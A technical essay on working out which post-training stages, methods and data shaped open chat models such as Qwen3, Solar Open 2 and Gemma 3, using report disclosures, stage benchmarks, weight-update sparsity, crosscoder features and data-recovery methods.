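When a report doesn't mention a step, that is stronger evidence that the team skipped it if teams that take the step usually report it. Suppose half of all teams merge checkpoints during post-training, and 60 percent of those teams report it. If a report does not mention merging, the probability that the team merged checkpoints falls from 50 to 29 percent. If only 10 percent of the teams that merge report it, the probability falls to 47 percent.

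The Solar report describes merging four checkpoints at the end of pretraining, after an overall drop in performance. The team would probably also have reported any merging during post-training, so the omission is moderate evidence that it did none. The Qwen report does not mention merging in either phase, so there is less reason to think the Qwen team would have reported any.

The Gemma and Qwen teams do not discuss their omissions in the main text of their reports. The Solar team says it omitted the data of its first two stages because these stages "follow established recipes". That reason would be adequate for a reader who wants to know the method, but an established recipe does not determine the training examples, and in the study of value preferences, changing only the examples could reverse a model's political leaning.

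### What settings can bound

With the number of updates and the learning rate, a researcher can estimate how far a stage could have moved the weights. AdamW, the usual optimizer, rescales each gradient so that one update normally changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate $\eta_t$, although it can exceed this several times over in unusual cases. Leaving aside weight decay, a stage of $T$ updates should therefore change any single weight $\theta_i$ by at most about

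$$|\Delta\theta_i| \lesssim \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t$$

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives enough detail about its DPO runs on Olmo to estimate how far training could move each parameter. The learning rate rose to a peak of 0.00001 and then declined over 625 updates. It averaged about half the peak, so each trained parameter moved by roughly 0.003 at most. These parameters belong to the small matrices that LoRA adds, not to the original weights.

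Such a limit can rule out a stage as the main source of a weight change. If a weight differs by 0.01 between the base and chat models, and one stage could have moved it by no more than 0.0005, then the other stages must account for most of the change. However, a stage with a small limit can still have a large effect on behaviour. The standard DPO run on Olmo, for example, raised net detection by 25.9 points.

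For the 235B Qwen3 model, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 170 updates for reasoning RL but no learning rate, so we can't calculate a limit on how far each weight could have moved. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the limit would be 0.00017, and at ten times that rate it would be 0.0017. The report also mentions a large batch size and many answers per problem, without giving either number. These would affect how much data the model saw, but not the limit, which for a given number of updates depends only on the learning rates.

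Even a known limit would be hard to use for the 32B model. Its base model is unreleased, so outsiders cannot compute the total change and compare it with the limit.

### What descriptions of data suggest

A description of training data can suggest where to look for a mechanism's origin. Upstage's agent data for Solar Open 2 include command-line tasks, and the examples emphasise writing tests for one's own work, running them and revising the work until it passes. If a researcher found a code-checking mechanism in the model, these examples would be an obvious candidate for its origin.

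A mechanism linked to agent scenarios would not point to a single training stage. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, the same scenarios supply tasks and checks for several parts of post-training. For office work, the team uses the same record of how well an attempt went to decide whether it enters the SFT data and to derive the RL rewards. The last phase of pretraining also included reasoning and agent data, so such a mechanism could have formed before post-training.

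Some influences would be hard to find even with the complete data. When the Solar team had models generate examples of web pages, games and other visual work, it gave them guidance such as best practices and warnings against clichés. It then simplified or removed this guidance before training on the results, so a habit could have come from an instruction that is absent from the training data. The team also doesn't identify the models that produced the office examples, describing them only as "capable agent models".

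The data description in the Solar Open 2 report is least helpful on refusal. The report names a safety specialist but doesn't describe its training examples, and it leaves out the data for the first two stages. A refusal direction found in the model would have at least three possible sources: the general SFT stage, the RL stage after it, and distillation from the safety specialist. The report contains no evidence for choosing among them.

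An improvement over an earlier model does not reveal which stage caused it either. On Upstage's own test of Korean office work, Solar Open 1 scored 3.4 and Solar Open 2 scored 86.8. The team credits its strong Korean results to the tokenizer, the pretraining data and the office scenarios. But the second model also has a new architecture and more than twice as many weights. Without a comparison that changes only the office scenarios, nobody can say how much of the difference came from them.

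### Reading the stage scores of Qwen3 32B

The Qwen team published benchmark scores for the 32B model after each of its last three training stages. The table shows some of these scores. The model wrote out its reasoning in every test except the one in the last row, which switches between answering with and without written reasoning. The tests of false premises, tool use and mode switching are the team's own.

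| Test | After reasoning RL | After Thinking Mode Fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Recognising false premises | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| Using tools | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Switching modes on request | not reported | 88.7 | 98.9 |

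These scores show when a behaviour changed, but not when the mechanism behind it formed. Tool use, for example, improved by 22.2 points over the last two stages, with 15.1 of those during general RL. The model already scored 63.3 before either stage, so general RL could have created a new way of calling tools, strengthened an old one, or only corrected the format of the calls. A score can also stay the same while later training replaces one mechanism with another.

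The table has no results for the base model or the cold-start checkpoint, so the 83.8 on AIME in its earliest column reflects all training up to the end of reasoning RL. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does give a starting point for the 235B model, whose AIME score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over the 170 updates of reasoning RL. The 235B model therefore gained most of its ability on this test before its first RL stage, even though the team kept the cold start small and did not aim for high performance in it.

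Mode switching is the strongest case for attributing a behaviour to a stage. The flags that control it are arbitrary strings that the team introduced in the third stage's SFT data. No earlier stage, as described, trained the model to connect them with reasoning or its absence. The connection very probably formed in the third stage, and general RL then improved it by rewarding the model for following the flags. This conclusion rests on both the data and the scores, and it applies only to the connection with the flags. The mechanisms for answering directly may have formed much earlier.

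The Qwen team has less support for another attribution. Users can limit how long Qwen3 reasons. At the limit, the software inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. The team reports that it never explicitly trained the model to do this and that the ability emerged from Thinking Mode Fusion. But the published curves, which show accuracy rising with a longer limit, are for the finished 235B model. The checkpoint from before Thinking Mode Fusion might have responded to the instruction just as well. The team could easily test that checkpoint, but outsiders cannot.

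Combining the scores with the data description can produce a more specific hypothesis. In the third stage, the stage 2 model generated the examples with reasoning from the first stage's mathematics, code, logic and science problems. The examples without reasoning covered a wider range of tasks, including question answering, creative writing and role-play. Yet the model became 10.9 points better at recognising false premises when it reasoned. Since the reasoning examples were on other subjects, the improvement may have come from the examples without reasoning and carried over to the reasoning mode. This hypothesis predicts a mechanism that works in both modes, which a researcher could look for in the released model. To show that the examples without reasoning caused the improvement, the Qwen team would have to repeat the stage without them.

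Small changes in the table may be due to chance. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the team sampled 64 answers to each, so random variation in the samples gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to about 1.2 points. The 0.5-point fall during general RL could easily be chance, but the total fall of 2.4 points over two stages is less likely to be. The team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised abilities.

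### Which model does a report describe?

That explanation may not apply to the larger flagship. The 235B model's AIME score rose slightly, from 85.1 at the end of reasoning RL to 85.7 in the finished model, over the two stages in which the 32B model's score fell. The difference is small, and the team may have measured the two 235B scores under different conditions. Still, a reader who applied the 32B table to the 235B model would expect a decline that its published scores do not show.

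The *Qwen3 Technical Report* takes its evidence about training stages from several models. It reports scores by stage for the 32B model, the course of reasoning RL for the 235B model, and a comparison of RL with on-policy distillation for an 8B model. The 8B model and the other distilled models did not go through the four-stage recipe. If a study finds a mechanism in "Qwen3" and then cites the four stages, readers need to check which size of model it examined.

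A name can be ambiguous across model generations too. Upstage took about 2 percent of the starting weights of Solar Open 2 from Solar Open 1 and initialised the rest at random. The report does not specify whether the copied weights came from before or after the older model's post-training. Little of the older model's behaviour may remain after about 12 trillion tokens of further pretraining, but it would be inaccurate to describe the base model as trained from random weights.

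### What one released checkpoint would add

Publishing the weights from one point during post-training would allow outsiders to run their own tests, including interventions. In the earlier argument, knowing only the base and chat models left $(K-1)d$ numbers free for a recipe with $K$ stages and $d$ weights. With $m$ intermediate checkpoints, each from the end of a different stage, this becomes

$$(K-1-m)\,d$$

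Which checkpoint is released matters as much as how many are. For Qwen3 32B, releasing the checkpoint from after reasoning RL would expose the combined change from the last two stages and let outsiders check whether the response to the inserted sentence was already present at that point. They still could not separate the cold start from reasoning RL, and without the base model they could not even compute the total change from those two stages. Releasing the checkpoint from before general RL would isolate the change from that stage.

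For Solar Open 2, a checkpoint of a teacher could be more useful than one of the student. A researcher studying refusal might learn most from the safety specialist, especially if Upstage released its checkpoints from both before and after RL.

### The origin of injected-concept detection in Gemma 3

Google's Gemma 3 27B chat model can report that an experimenter has injected a concept into its activations. The same ability appeared in Olmo during DPO, which suggests but does not show that Gemma also acquired it from DPO. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested part of this idea by applying DPO to Gemma's base model, using 5,000 of Olmo's preference pairs and three values of $\beta$, the setting that controls how closely the model is held to its starting point.

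| Gemma 3 27B model | Net detection (points) |
|---|---|
| Base | −2.7 ± 1.2 |
| Base with DPO, $\beta$ = 0.005 | +4.6 ± 0.9 |
| Base with DPO, $\beta$ = 0.01 | +3.2 ± 0.8 |
| Base with DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | −4.9 ± 3.3 |
| Google's chat model | +38.2 ± 1.5 |

DPO can therefore produce some net detection in Gemma. The best run closed 7.3 points of the 40.9-point gap between the base and chat models, or about 18 percent. The worst setting for Gemma, 0.1, was the best for Olmo. None of the Gemma runs included SFT before DPO, which may have lowered their scores, since DPO did better in Olmo when it followed SFT. The experiment shows what DPO can do to this base model with a small amount of generic data, but it is no evidence that Google used DPO.

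The main text of the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes distillation, reward-based RL, SFT and RLHF, and does not mention DPO. This removes the main reason for crediting DPO, though it does not exclude it. Four kinds of explanation remain:

| Possible origin | Evidence for it | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based RL | The report names it, and it favours better answers over worse ones, as DPO does | Nobody has tested RL alone for this effect |
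| Distillation from the chat teacher | The report names it, and the teacher may have had the ability | The teacher is unnamed |
| An unlisted preference stage, in Gemma or its teacher | DPO works in Olmo and slightly in Gemma | No sign of such a stage in the report |
| A combination of stages or averaged models | DPO alone produced little of the effect | The order and the intermediate checkpoints are missing |

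RL seems the best candidate, because all the successful Olmo runs trained on a contrast between better and worse answers, and both BOND and RL with rewards provide one. But this is an argument by analogy from one family of methods to another.

In Olmo, SFT on good answers did not produce net detection, which suggests that imitating good answers is not enough. This is weaker evidence against distillation than against SFT, because the Gemma student may have matched its teacher's full probabilities, which contain information about which answers the teacher considers worse. The report confirms that the team used full probabilities, or a large sample of them, during pretraining, but does not state whether it did so in post-training. Distillation during pretraining was not sufficient by itself, because the base model does not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one.

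The score's components show that the chat model reports real injections no more often than the base model, which reports injections whether or not there are any. Post-training added a default answer of "No", with an exception when something has been injected, and an explanation has to account for both.

Different stages could have produced the default and the exception. The Gemma team tried to reduce hallucinations by including data that encouraged hedging and refusals. Such data could plausibly teach a model to deny having unusual thoughts. But a model that always answered "No" would have a net detection of zero, so something else must have preserved or created the exception. There is also some evidence that hedging is not the source of the whole effect, since detection did not improve when the researchers used DPO to make five chat models more tentative. Those models had already completed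 post-training, so the result does not show what hedging data would do to a base model.

The report implies but does not state that distillation came before RL. If so, one checkpoint from between the two stages would narrow the possibilities. If that checkpoint already scored about 38 points, the ability did not first appear during RL. If it reported injections at random, like the base model, both the default and the exception must have come later. If it always answered "No", the model learned the default during distillation or an unlisted stage before RL, and the exception appeared during RL or afterwards.

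## Can the weights show which training method changed them?

Subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's shows the total change from post-training, but not how much each stage contributed. If each training method changed weights in its own recognisable way, a researcher might be able to separate these contributions and identify stages that the technical report left out. The best-known proposed difference is that reinforcement learning (RL) seems to leave most weights unchanged, while SFT changes nearly all of them.

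### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public checkpoints from before and after a known stage. It reports update sparsity, the share of weights that the stage left unchanged. This was 68.5 to 96.0 percent for RL, a label the paper also applies to DPO and similar preference methods, and 6 to 15 percent for SFT. Long training did not remove the difference. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by RL directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, 86 percent of the weights were unchanged.

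The few weights that change during training seem to be enough to reproduce its results. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run, updating only the weights that the original run had changed. The new model did at least as well on every test, and 94 percent of its weights matched those of the original. The updates were sparse but not low-rank, with update matrices averaging more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. Assuming low-rank updates to separate the training stages would therefore be a mistake for these models.

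The mark does not follow the algorithm, however. This table shows the percentage of weights left unchanged, depending on whether the training data resembled what the model already produced:

| Method | Similar data | Dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 91.2 and 69.4 | 6.8 |
| DPO | 81.4 | about 7 |

The two sparse SFT models were trained on correct answers sampled from the model itself. Anyone who took sparsity as a sign of RL would mislabel both, and would mistake DPO on unfamiliar data for SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the data are a primary cause of the sparsity. But the models in this comparison also differ in other ways, and later work suggests that sparsity depends on how far each training step moves the weights and the numerical precision used to store them.

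### Rounding and step size

Developers usually run and release models in bf16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives the spacing around a weight $w$ as

$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A weight that starts on one of these values has to move by more than half the spacing before its stored value changes.

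For a weight of 0.02, the spacing between storable values is about 0.00012, so the weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. The usual optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.000001, common in RL, the stored value would change after about 61 steps in the same direction. At 0.00005, which some SFT runs use, it would change on the second step. A weight of 0.0002 has a much finer spacing and would change after a single step even at the lower rate.

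Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO. About 99 percent of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent of the bf16 values stayed the same. This is because small changes accumulate in a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, which the training software rounds to bf16 for each pass through the model. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports that the 32-bit update can be nearly dense while the bf16 update is about 99 percent sparse. The same RL run could therefore look sparse or dense depending on which copy the developer published.

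These figures are for single steps, and a whole run changes far more weights. If every step changed a different 1 percent of the weights, 100 steps would change all of them. Real runs change fewer, partly because small weights cross rounding boundaries repeatedly while large ones rarely cross any.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remeasured whole stages with a stricter test. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which can hide changes in very small weights. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.1 percent of the weight's size. Neighbouring bf16 values differ by at least about 0.4 percent, so this test detects every stored change.

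| Starting model | Stage | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B Base | SFT (Klear-Reasoner) | 0.6 |
| Klear-Reasoner SFT | GRPO | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 14B Base | SFT (UniReason) | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 14B Base | GRPO (UniReason) | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | A long RL run on mixed tasks | 36.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | GRPO | 91.7 |

The gap between SFT and RL remained, but RL changed more weights in some models than the earlier figures suggested. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that most of the sparsity disappears with 32-bit storage, although the model performs no better on the task.

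The original comparison between SFT and RL did not hold the learning rate constant. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports the rates used to train the compared checkpoints. The SFT runs averaged 9 × 10⁻⁶, while two of the RL runs used 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. The run at 5 × 10⁻⁷, which trained Eurus 2, followed an SFT stage with a rate forty times higher.

The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation either. The SFT stage of the 70B Tulu 3 model used a rate of 0.000002, only twice that of one of the RL runs, yet it changed at least 85 percent of the weights, while that RL run changed about 19 percent. The two models differ in size and training length, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the number of steps, or how consistently they push a weight in one direction, also matters.

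The optimizer is another confound. AdamW rescales gradients, so even a weight with small gradients moves by about the learning rate. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't rescale them, so small gradients produce small changes. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that SGD produced much sparser updates than AdamW in RL, probably because rounding removed more of the small changes. So two developers could use the same RL algorithm on the same data and leave very different numbers of weights unchanged.

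Sparsity and RL are still linked in practice. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, which gives developers a reason to use low rates for it. A sparse update is therefore some evidence of RL given current practice, but SFT at a low learning rate could also produce one, and a new RL method that stays stable at higher rates might not.

### Which weights change

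Which weights changed might be more informative than how many changed. Zhu and colleagues studied five models that different teams had trained by RL from the same 1.5B model, with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they took the weights in one middle layer that at least one run had changed, and calculated the fraction that both had changed. This overlap was about 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if each run had changed weights at random. The changes also formed stripes along the rows or columns of the matrices.

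Mukherjee and colleagues found similar agreement between a DPO run and a run of PRIME, an online RL method. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59.1 percent also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0 percent expected by chance. This consistency helps predict which weights RL will change in a given model, but it makes the pattern less useful for identifying the method, because runs from the same starting model leave similar patterns even when their algorithms and data differ.

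Rounding could explain part of the overlap. Small weights change more readily in bf16, and two runs from the same model start with the same small weights. A chance level that treats all weights alike doesn't account for this. A fairer one would compare each weight only with others of similar size.

Zhu and colleagues argue that precision alone can't explain the sparsity, since the software accumulates updates in 32 bits and persistent movements would eventually show. They argue that the pretrained model's structure steers RL away from its "principal" weights, those that contribute most to the strongest directions in each matrix, while SFT targets them. They report that RL restricted to principal weights did worst, while RL restricted to small, non-principal weights closely followed ordinary RL. But principal weights tend to be large, and large weights are also the hardest to change in bf16.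 Repeating the comparison with 32-bit weights throughout would help separate the two explanations.

The output head, the model's last matrix, turns activations into next-token scores and might also show which training method was used. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that SFT changed it substantially in a 7B model and RLVR did not, although both methods concentrated their changes in the middle layers. A changed output head could therefore suggest that a recipe included SFT. However, a low learning rate might leave the head unchanged under either method, so an unknown recipe would still need a comparison at equal learning rates.

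### SFT and GRPO on the same problems

Applying several methods to one starting model avoids many of the differences between public checkpoints. Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained the 7B chat version of OLMo 2 on about 91,000 school-level mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT. They saved 20 checkpoints from each run and measured how much every attention and MLP matrix had changed.

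SFT and GRPO both changed the query and key matrices most. These matrices determine which earlier tokens an attention head reads from. SFT made much larger changes overall and also altered the MLPs in the middle layers more. The model's next-token probabilities moved away from the original model's quickly under SFT and slowly under GRPO.

Rajani and colleagues used the same problems, batch sizes and random seed for both methods, but the learning rate was about 0.000001 for GRPO and 0.00005 for SFT. When they raised the rate for GRPO, training became unstable and left the model worse than it started. SFT also used solutions written by DeepSeek R1, while GRPO used the model's own. The starting model had already gone through RLVR, so it may have had less left to learn from GRPO. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge all this and describe the differences in the weights as only a rough indication.

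In their follow-up, they ran SFT again but trained only the query and key matrices, which had changed most. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test fell below that of the starting model, so training these matrices alone was not enough to reproduce the improvement from full SFT. The result is a reason to be cautious about using large weight changes to locate a mechanism.

Like sparse weight changes, small changes in output probabilities are not specific to RL. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep a small image-classification network closest to its original predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. Across their experiments, the divergence between the outputs of the original and trained models predicted forgetting more consistently than the size or sparsity of weight changes.

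### Feature-level marks

Training methods might leave clearer marks in a model's features than in its raw weights. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B Base and Qwen2.5 7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, separately with GRPO and with SFT. They then trained crosscoders to compare each resulting model with its base, and another to compare the base, GRPO and SFT models together.

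Most features were shared. SFT produced many features strongly specific to the trained model, but RL produced few. The most distinctive SFT features appeared early and mostly stayed the same across five checkpoints, while the most distinctive RL features kept changing until late in training. The pattern recurred in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Shi and colleagues attribute these differences "solely" to the training methods. But their SFT runs used a learning rate fifty times that of their RL runs, and a larger Qwen3 model wrote the SFT solutions. The extra features could come from larger weight updates or from training on text unlike the model's own. Training a copy with SFT on the RL model's own answers, at the same learning rate, would be a better test.

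The crosscoders add their own uncertainty. Shi and colleagues used the original penalty on direction lengths, which produced 58 false features out of 59 when Minder and colleagues compared two checkpoints of a reasoning model. For the comparison over time, Shi and colleagues used a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint. They warn that features with the same number in different crosscoders may not correspond, and they don't explain how they matched features between checkpoints. If the RL features differ only slightly from the base model's, small variations between crosscoders could also reorder the list of the most distinctive ones.

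They then looked for features that help RL-trained models on subjects other than mathematics. Using questions that the RL model answered correctly but the base model did not, they selected 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model that were more active after RL. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14 to 46 percent of the questions, depending on the test. Strengthening them in the base models corrected 12.5 to 56 percent.

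These interventions show that the features can affect answers, but the researchers' choice of questions exaggerates the effect. They tested the RL model only on questions it had answered correctly and the base model only on questions it had answered incorrectly, so any change in accuracy had to be a drop for the RL model and a gain for the base model. On OpenBookQA, random guessing among the four options would get 25 percent right. With the features strengthened, one model got 36.3 percent right and the other got 12.5 percent. Repeating the intervention on randomly chosen features would show how much of the change is specific to the selected features. The researchers also selected the features by comparing RL with the base model, not with SFT, so SFT may strengthen some of them too.

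### Six preference methods

Telling preference methods apart is harder than telling SFT from RL. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to chat models from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families, with 3 to 4 billion weights each: DPO, GRPO, PPO (an older RL algorithm), SimPO, ORPO and KTO. All six used versions of the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback.

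For each trained model, Sinha and colleagues tested how well a linear probe could tell chosen from rejected answers using the model's activations. GRPO and KTO made the answers easier to tell apart, while PPO and SimPO made little difference. DPO and ORPO made them harder to tell apart in Llama and Qwen, which the researchers attribute to DPO rotating features and ORPO weakening them. They also stress that one method can have different internal effects in different model families.

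Some of the ORPO runs had damaged the models. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored by another language model, ORPO lowered Llama from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen from 7.35 to 5.41, but SmolLM only from 4.84 to 4.70. ORPO reduced the probe's accuracy in the two families whose scores fell most, so weakened features may be a sign of a failed run. This can't explain the DPO results, because DPO slightly raised the scores of both Llama and Qwen.

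Training settings also leave marks on the weights. Sinha and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, so the MLPs could not change, and no update to an attention matrix could have a rank above 16. Mukherjee and colleagues found DPO updates of nearly full rank in models whose developers had trained every weight. A low-rank update confined to the attention matrices would therefore be good evidence of LoRA, but it would not identify the training method, because developers can use LoRA with SFT, DPO or RL.

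On-policy distillation is even harder to identify from the weights. The student generates the training text, as in RL, so the updates could plausibly be sparse at a low learning rate. Off-policy distillation on a teacher's written answers is SFT, so it can't leave a distinct mark of its own.

### Adding the stages together

All of these comparisons examine the change across one stage. An auditor with only a base and a chat model has the sum of several. Suppose SFT changes 95 percent of the weights, and RL then changes 20 percent, chosen independently. If RL never restores a weight to its exact earlier value, the weights divide like this:

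| | Changed by RL | Not changed by RL |
|---|---|---|
| Changed by SFT | 19% | 76% |
| Not changed by SFT | 1% | 4% |

The total difference shows 96 percent of the weights changed. RL left 80 percent of them alone, but this is no longer visible, because SFT had already changed nearly all of those. In general, if stage $k$ changes a fraction $c_k$ of the weights independently of the others, the fraction that remains unchanged is

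$$(1-c_1)(1-c_2)\cdots(1-c_K)$$

Many recipes can leave the same fraction of weights unchanged. Two stages that each change 80 percent of the weights leave 4 percent unchanged (20 percent of 20 percent), and so does a single SFT stage that changes 96 percent. To detect the RL stage by subtraction, the auditor would have to know the share of weights SFT changed to within one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues measured shares from about 81 to 99 percent.

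In Klear-Reasoner, for example, SFT left 0.6 percent of the weights unchanged and GRPO left 69.5 percent unchanged. If the two sets of changes were independent, about 0.4 percent would be unchanged after both stages, so the whole recipe would look almost exactly like SFT alone.

The reverse inference is safer. If most of a chat model's bf16 weights are identical to those of its true parent, no stage changed nearly all of them, unless a later step restored the old values. A sparse overall change is therefore evidence against a long SFT stage with large steps. We can learn almost nothing from a dense overall change about whether RL also took place.

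Other traces might be easier to detect after the weight changes from several stages are added together. For example, a changed output head could remain visible after an RL stage that barely alters it. Traces that depend on RL leaving part of the weights alone are the easiest to lose, because any earlier or later stage can change that part. If only a teacher was trained with RL, as with most of Motif 3's specialists, the RL updates are not part of the student's weight change.

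### What a stage classifier would have to pass

A classifier that combines many weak marks might recover something that no single mark shows. It would need to learn from complete recipes with known stages, because its input at test time is the total weight change from all stages combined. None of the studies above tests this. They all start from checkpoints whose relation to a particular stage is already known.

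A classifier could easily appear to succeed on the 15 single-stage comparisons by Zhu and colleagues. The rule "label a model RL if more than 25 percent of its weights are unchanged" gets all 15 right, but it would mislabel both sparse SFT models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined and would almost certainly label the full Klear-Reasoner recipe as SFT only. All 15 models also belong to the Qwen family or descend from it, and five of the 12 RL runs began from the same checkpoint.

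The classifier's training set would therefore have to vary settings independently of the training method. It should include SFT with small steps and RL with the largest steps that keep training stable, several optimizers, both LoRA and full training, 32-bit and 16-bit weights, merged models, and models distilled from RL-trained teachers. It should also include versions of recipes with one stage removed, so that the classifier learns what that stage adds to the total weight change.

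The test set should come from developers who are not in the training set. Developers tend to reuse data, software and learning rates, so if models from the same developer appeared in both sets, the classifier could identify the developer and predict its usual recipe. For the same reason, a hundred checkpoints from one run count as one recipe. Even if the classifier were right on all 20 of 20 independent recipes, its error rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Few developers have published enough to supply that many recipes.

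An auditor also needs to know how often the classifier is wrong at each level of confidence. About 80 percent of the predictions made with 80 percent confidence should be correct. The error rate depends on how common a stage is. Suppose a classifier detects DPO in 90 percent of the recipes that include it and wrongly detects it in 20 percent of those that don't. If half of all recipes use DPO, a positive result is right 82 percent of the time. If a tenth do, it is right only 33 percent of the time.

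A classifier that passed these tests could help fill gaps in a technical report, for example by estimating whether Google used DPO on Gemma 3. It would not show that DPO gave the model its ability to detect injected concepts.

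## Can the undisclosed training data be recovered from the weights?

Knowing which method trained a chat model would not reveal its training data. Researchers have tried to recover such data either by searching a public collection for texts that would have moved the base model's weights in the observed direction, or by making the chat model write out its training examples.

### Selecting substitute data

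Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, developed a method called SELECT, which needs a base model $\theta_0$ and a fine-tuned model $\theta_f$. It doesn't reconstruct the original texts, but looks for others that could have had the same effect:

1. Take a large corpus. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, use it to label every text.
2. For each text, compute the direction in which one training step would move the model. To save computation, use only the last layer and compress each direction to 4,096 numbers.
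3. Choose the text whose direction best matches the observed change, $\theta_f - \theta_0$.
4. Keep adding texts, each time choosing the one that brings the combined direction of the selection closest to that change.

A text's direction can change as the model trains, so the method also computes it at several points on the straight line between the two models.

Step 4 prevents the method from choosing many texts that all change the weights in the same way. Suppose the observed change in two weights is (1, 1). Two nearly identical texts each change the weights by (3, 2), and a third changes them by (1, 2). The two similar texts match the observed direction best individually, but their sum, (6, 4), is no closer to it than either text alone. Adding one of them to the third text gives (4, 4), which has the same direction as (1, 1).

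Morris and colleagues knew the training data in every test because they had fine-tuned the target models themselves, in a single stage. For classification, they trained GPT-2 medium (355 million weights) on 10,000 examples per task. Each selection method then chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the researchers trained a new model on those passages. The table shows the new models' accuracy in percent.

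| Task | Random texts | Best individual matches | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 66 | 48 | 80 | 88 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 40 | 20 | 60 | 88 |
| Film reviews | 55 | 53 | 64 | 81 |

They also fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models on ordinary text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the 3B model, perplexity was 3.31 with random texts, 2.30 with SELECT and 2.01 with the true data. For the 1B model, SELECT reached 2.61, but choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, so using the weight change helped very little.

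The selected texts were hardly more similar to the true data than random texts. On a measure of distance in meaning, the 3B selection scored 1.329 and the random texts 1.331. In a separate check, the distance fell to 0.685 when true examples replaced the selected ones. SELECT can therefore find useful training data that isn't close to the original.

The results also depend on the corpus. When the researchers searched for substitute news data, accuracy ranged from 36 percent with a corpus of film reviews to 82 percent with a corpus of news. If the corpus contained some of the true training examples, the selected data was closer to the original, so the method may help locate leaked data.

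Morris and colleagues mention Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of the releases they have in mind, but they did not test a released chat model. Such a model would be harder because its total weight change combines several stages. Recipes A and B in the earlier two-weight example both end at (3, 1), so SELECT would choose the same texts for both. SELECT also assumes that each text changes the weights through the next-token loss. If DPO or reinforcement learning caused part of the change, SELECT would still return texts that fit the change, even if the developer never trained on anything like them.

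### Prompting a model to reproduce its examples

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Developers normally introduce these markers in post-training, so a model may associate them with its post-training data. The method works like this:

1. Give the model only the markers that come before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, usually followed by an answer.
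2. Repeat this many times.
3. Remove the markers and use an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
4. Find the most similar example in the real training data, and count the text as memorised if the similarity is at least 0.95.

Step 4 requires the real data, so Barbero and colleagues tested two models whose data are public. One was OLMo 2 13B, with 939,344 SFT examples. The texts it generated after the full opening had an average similarity of 0.892 to their closest SFT example, compared with 0.857 when it was given only the marker that begins a document.

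Almost none of the texts counted as memorised when compared by their characters. This method is estimated to miss at least nine tenths of the extractable data. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question but changed the multiple-choice options. The two versions scored 0.986 for similarity in meaning but only 0.699 for similarity in characters.

Matching by meaning can also count examples that the model hasn't memorised. One match, with a similarity of 0.95, was a problem about a girl who had been 54 inches tall and had a brother, while the training example had 55 inches and a sister. The model may have learned this type of problem without memorising that example. Measuring the same similarity for comparable problems outside the training data would show how often such matches occur without memorisation.

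Barbero and colleagues then used another model to filter the extracted examples and trained the 7B version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 of them. They compared it with a model trained on the original SFT data. The table shows scores in percent.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
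| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

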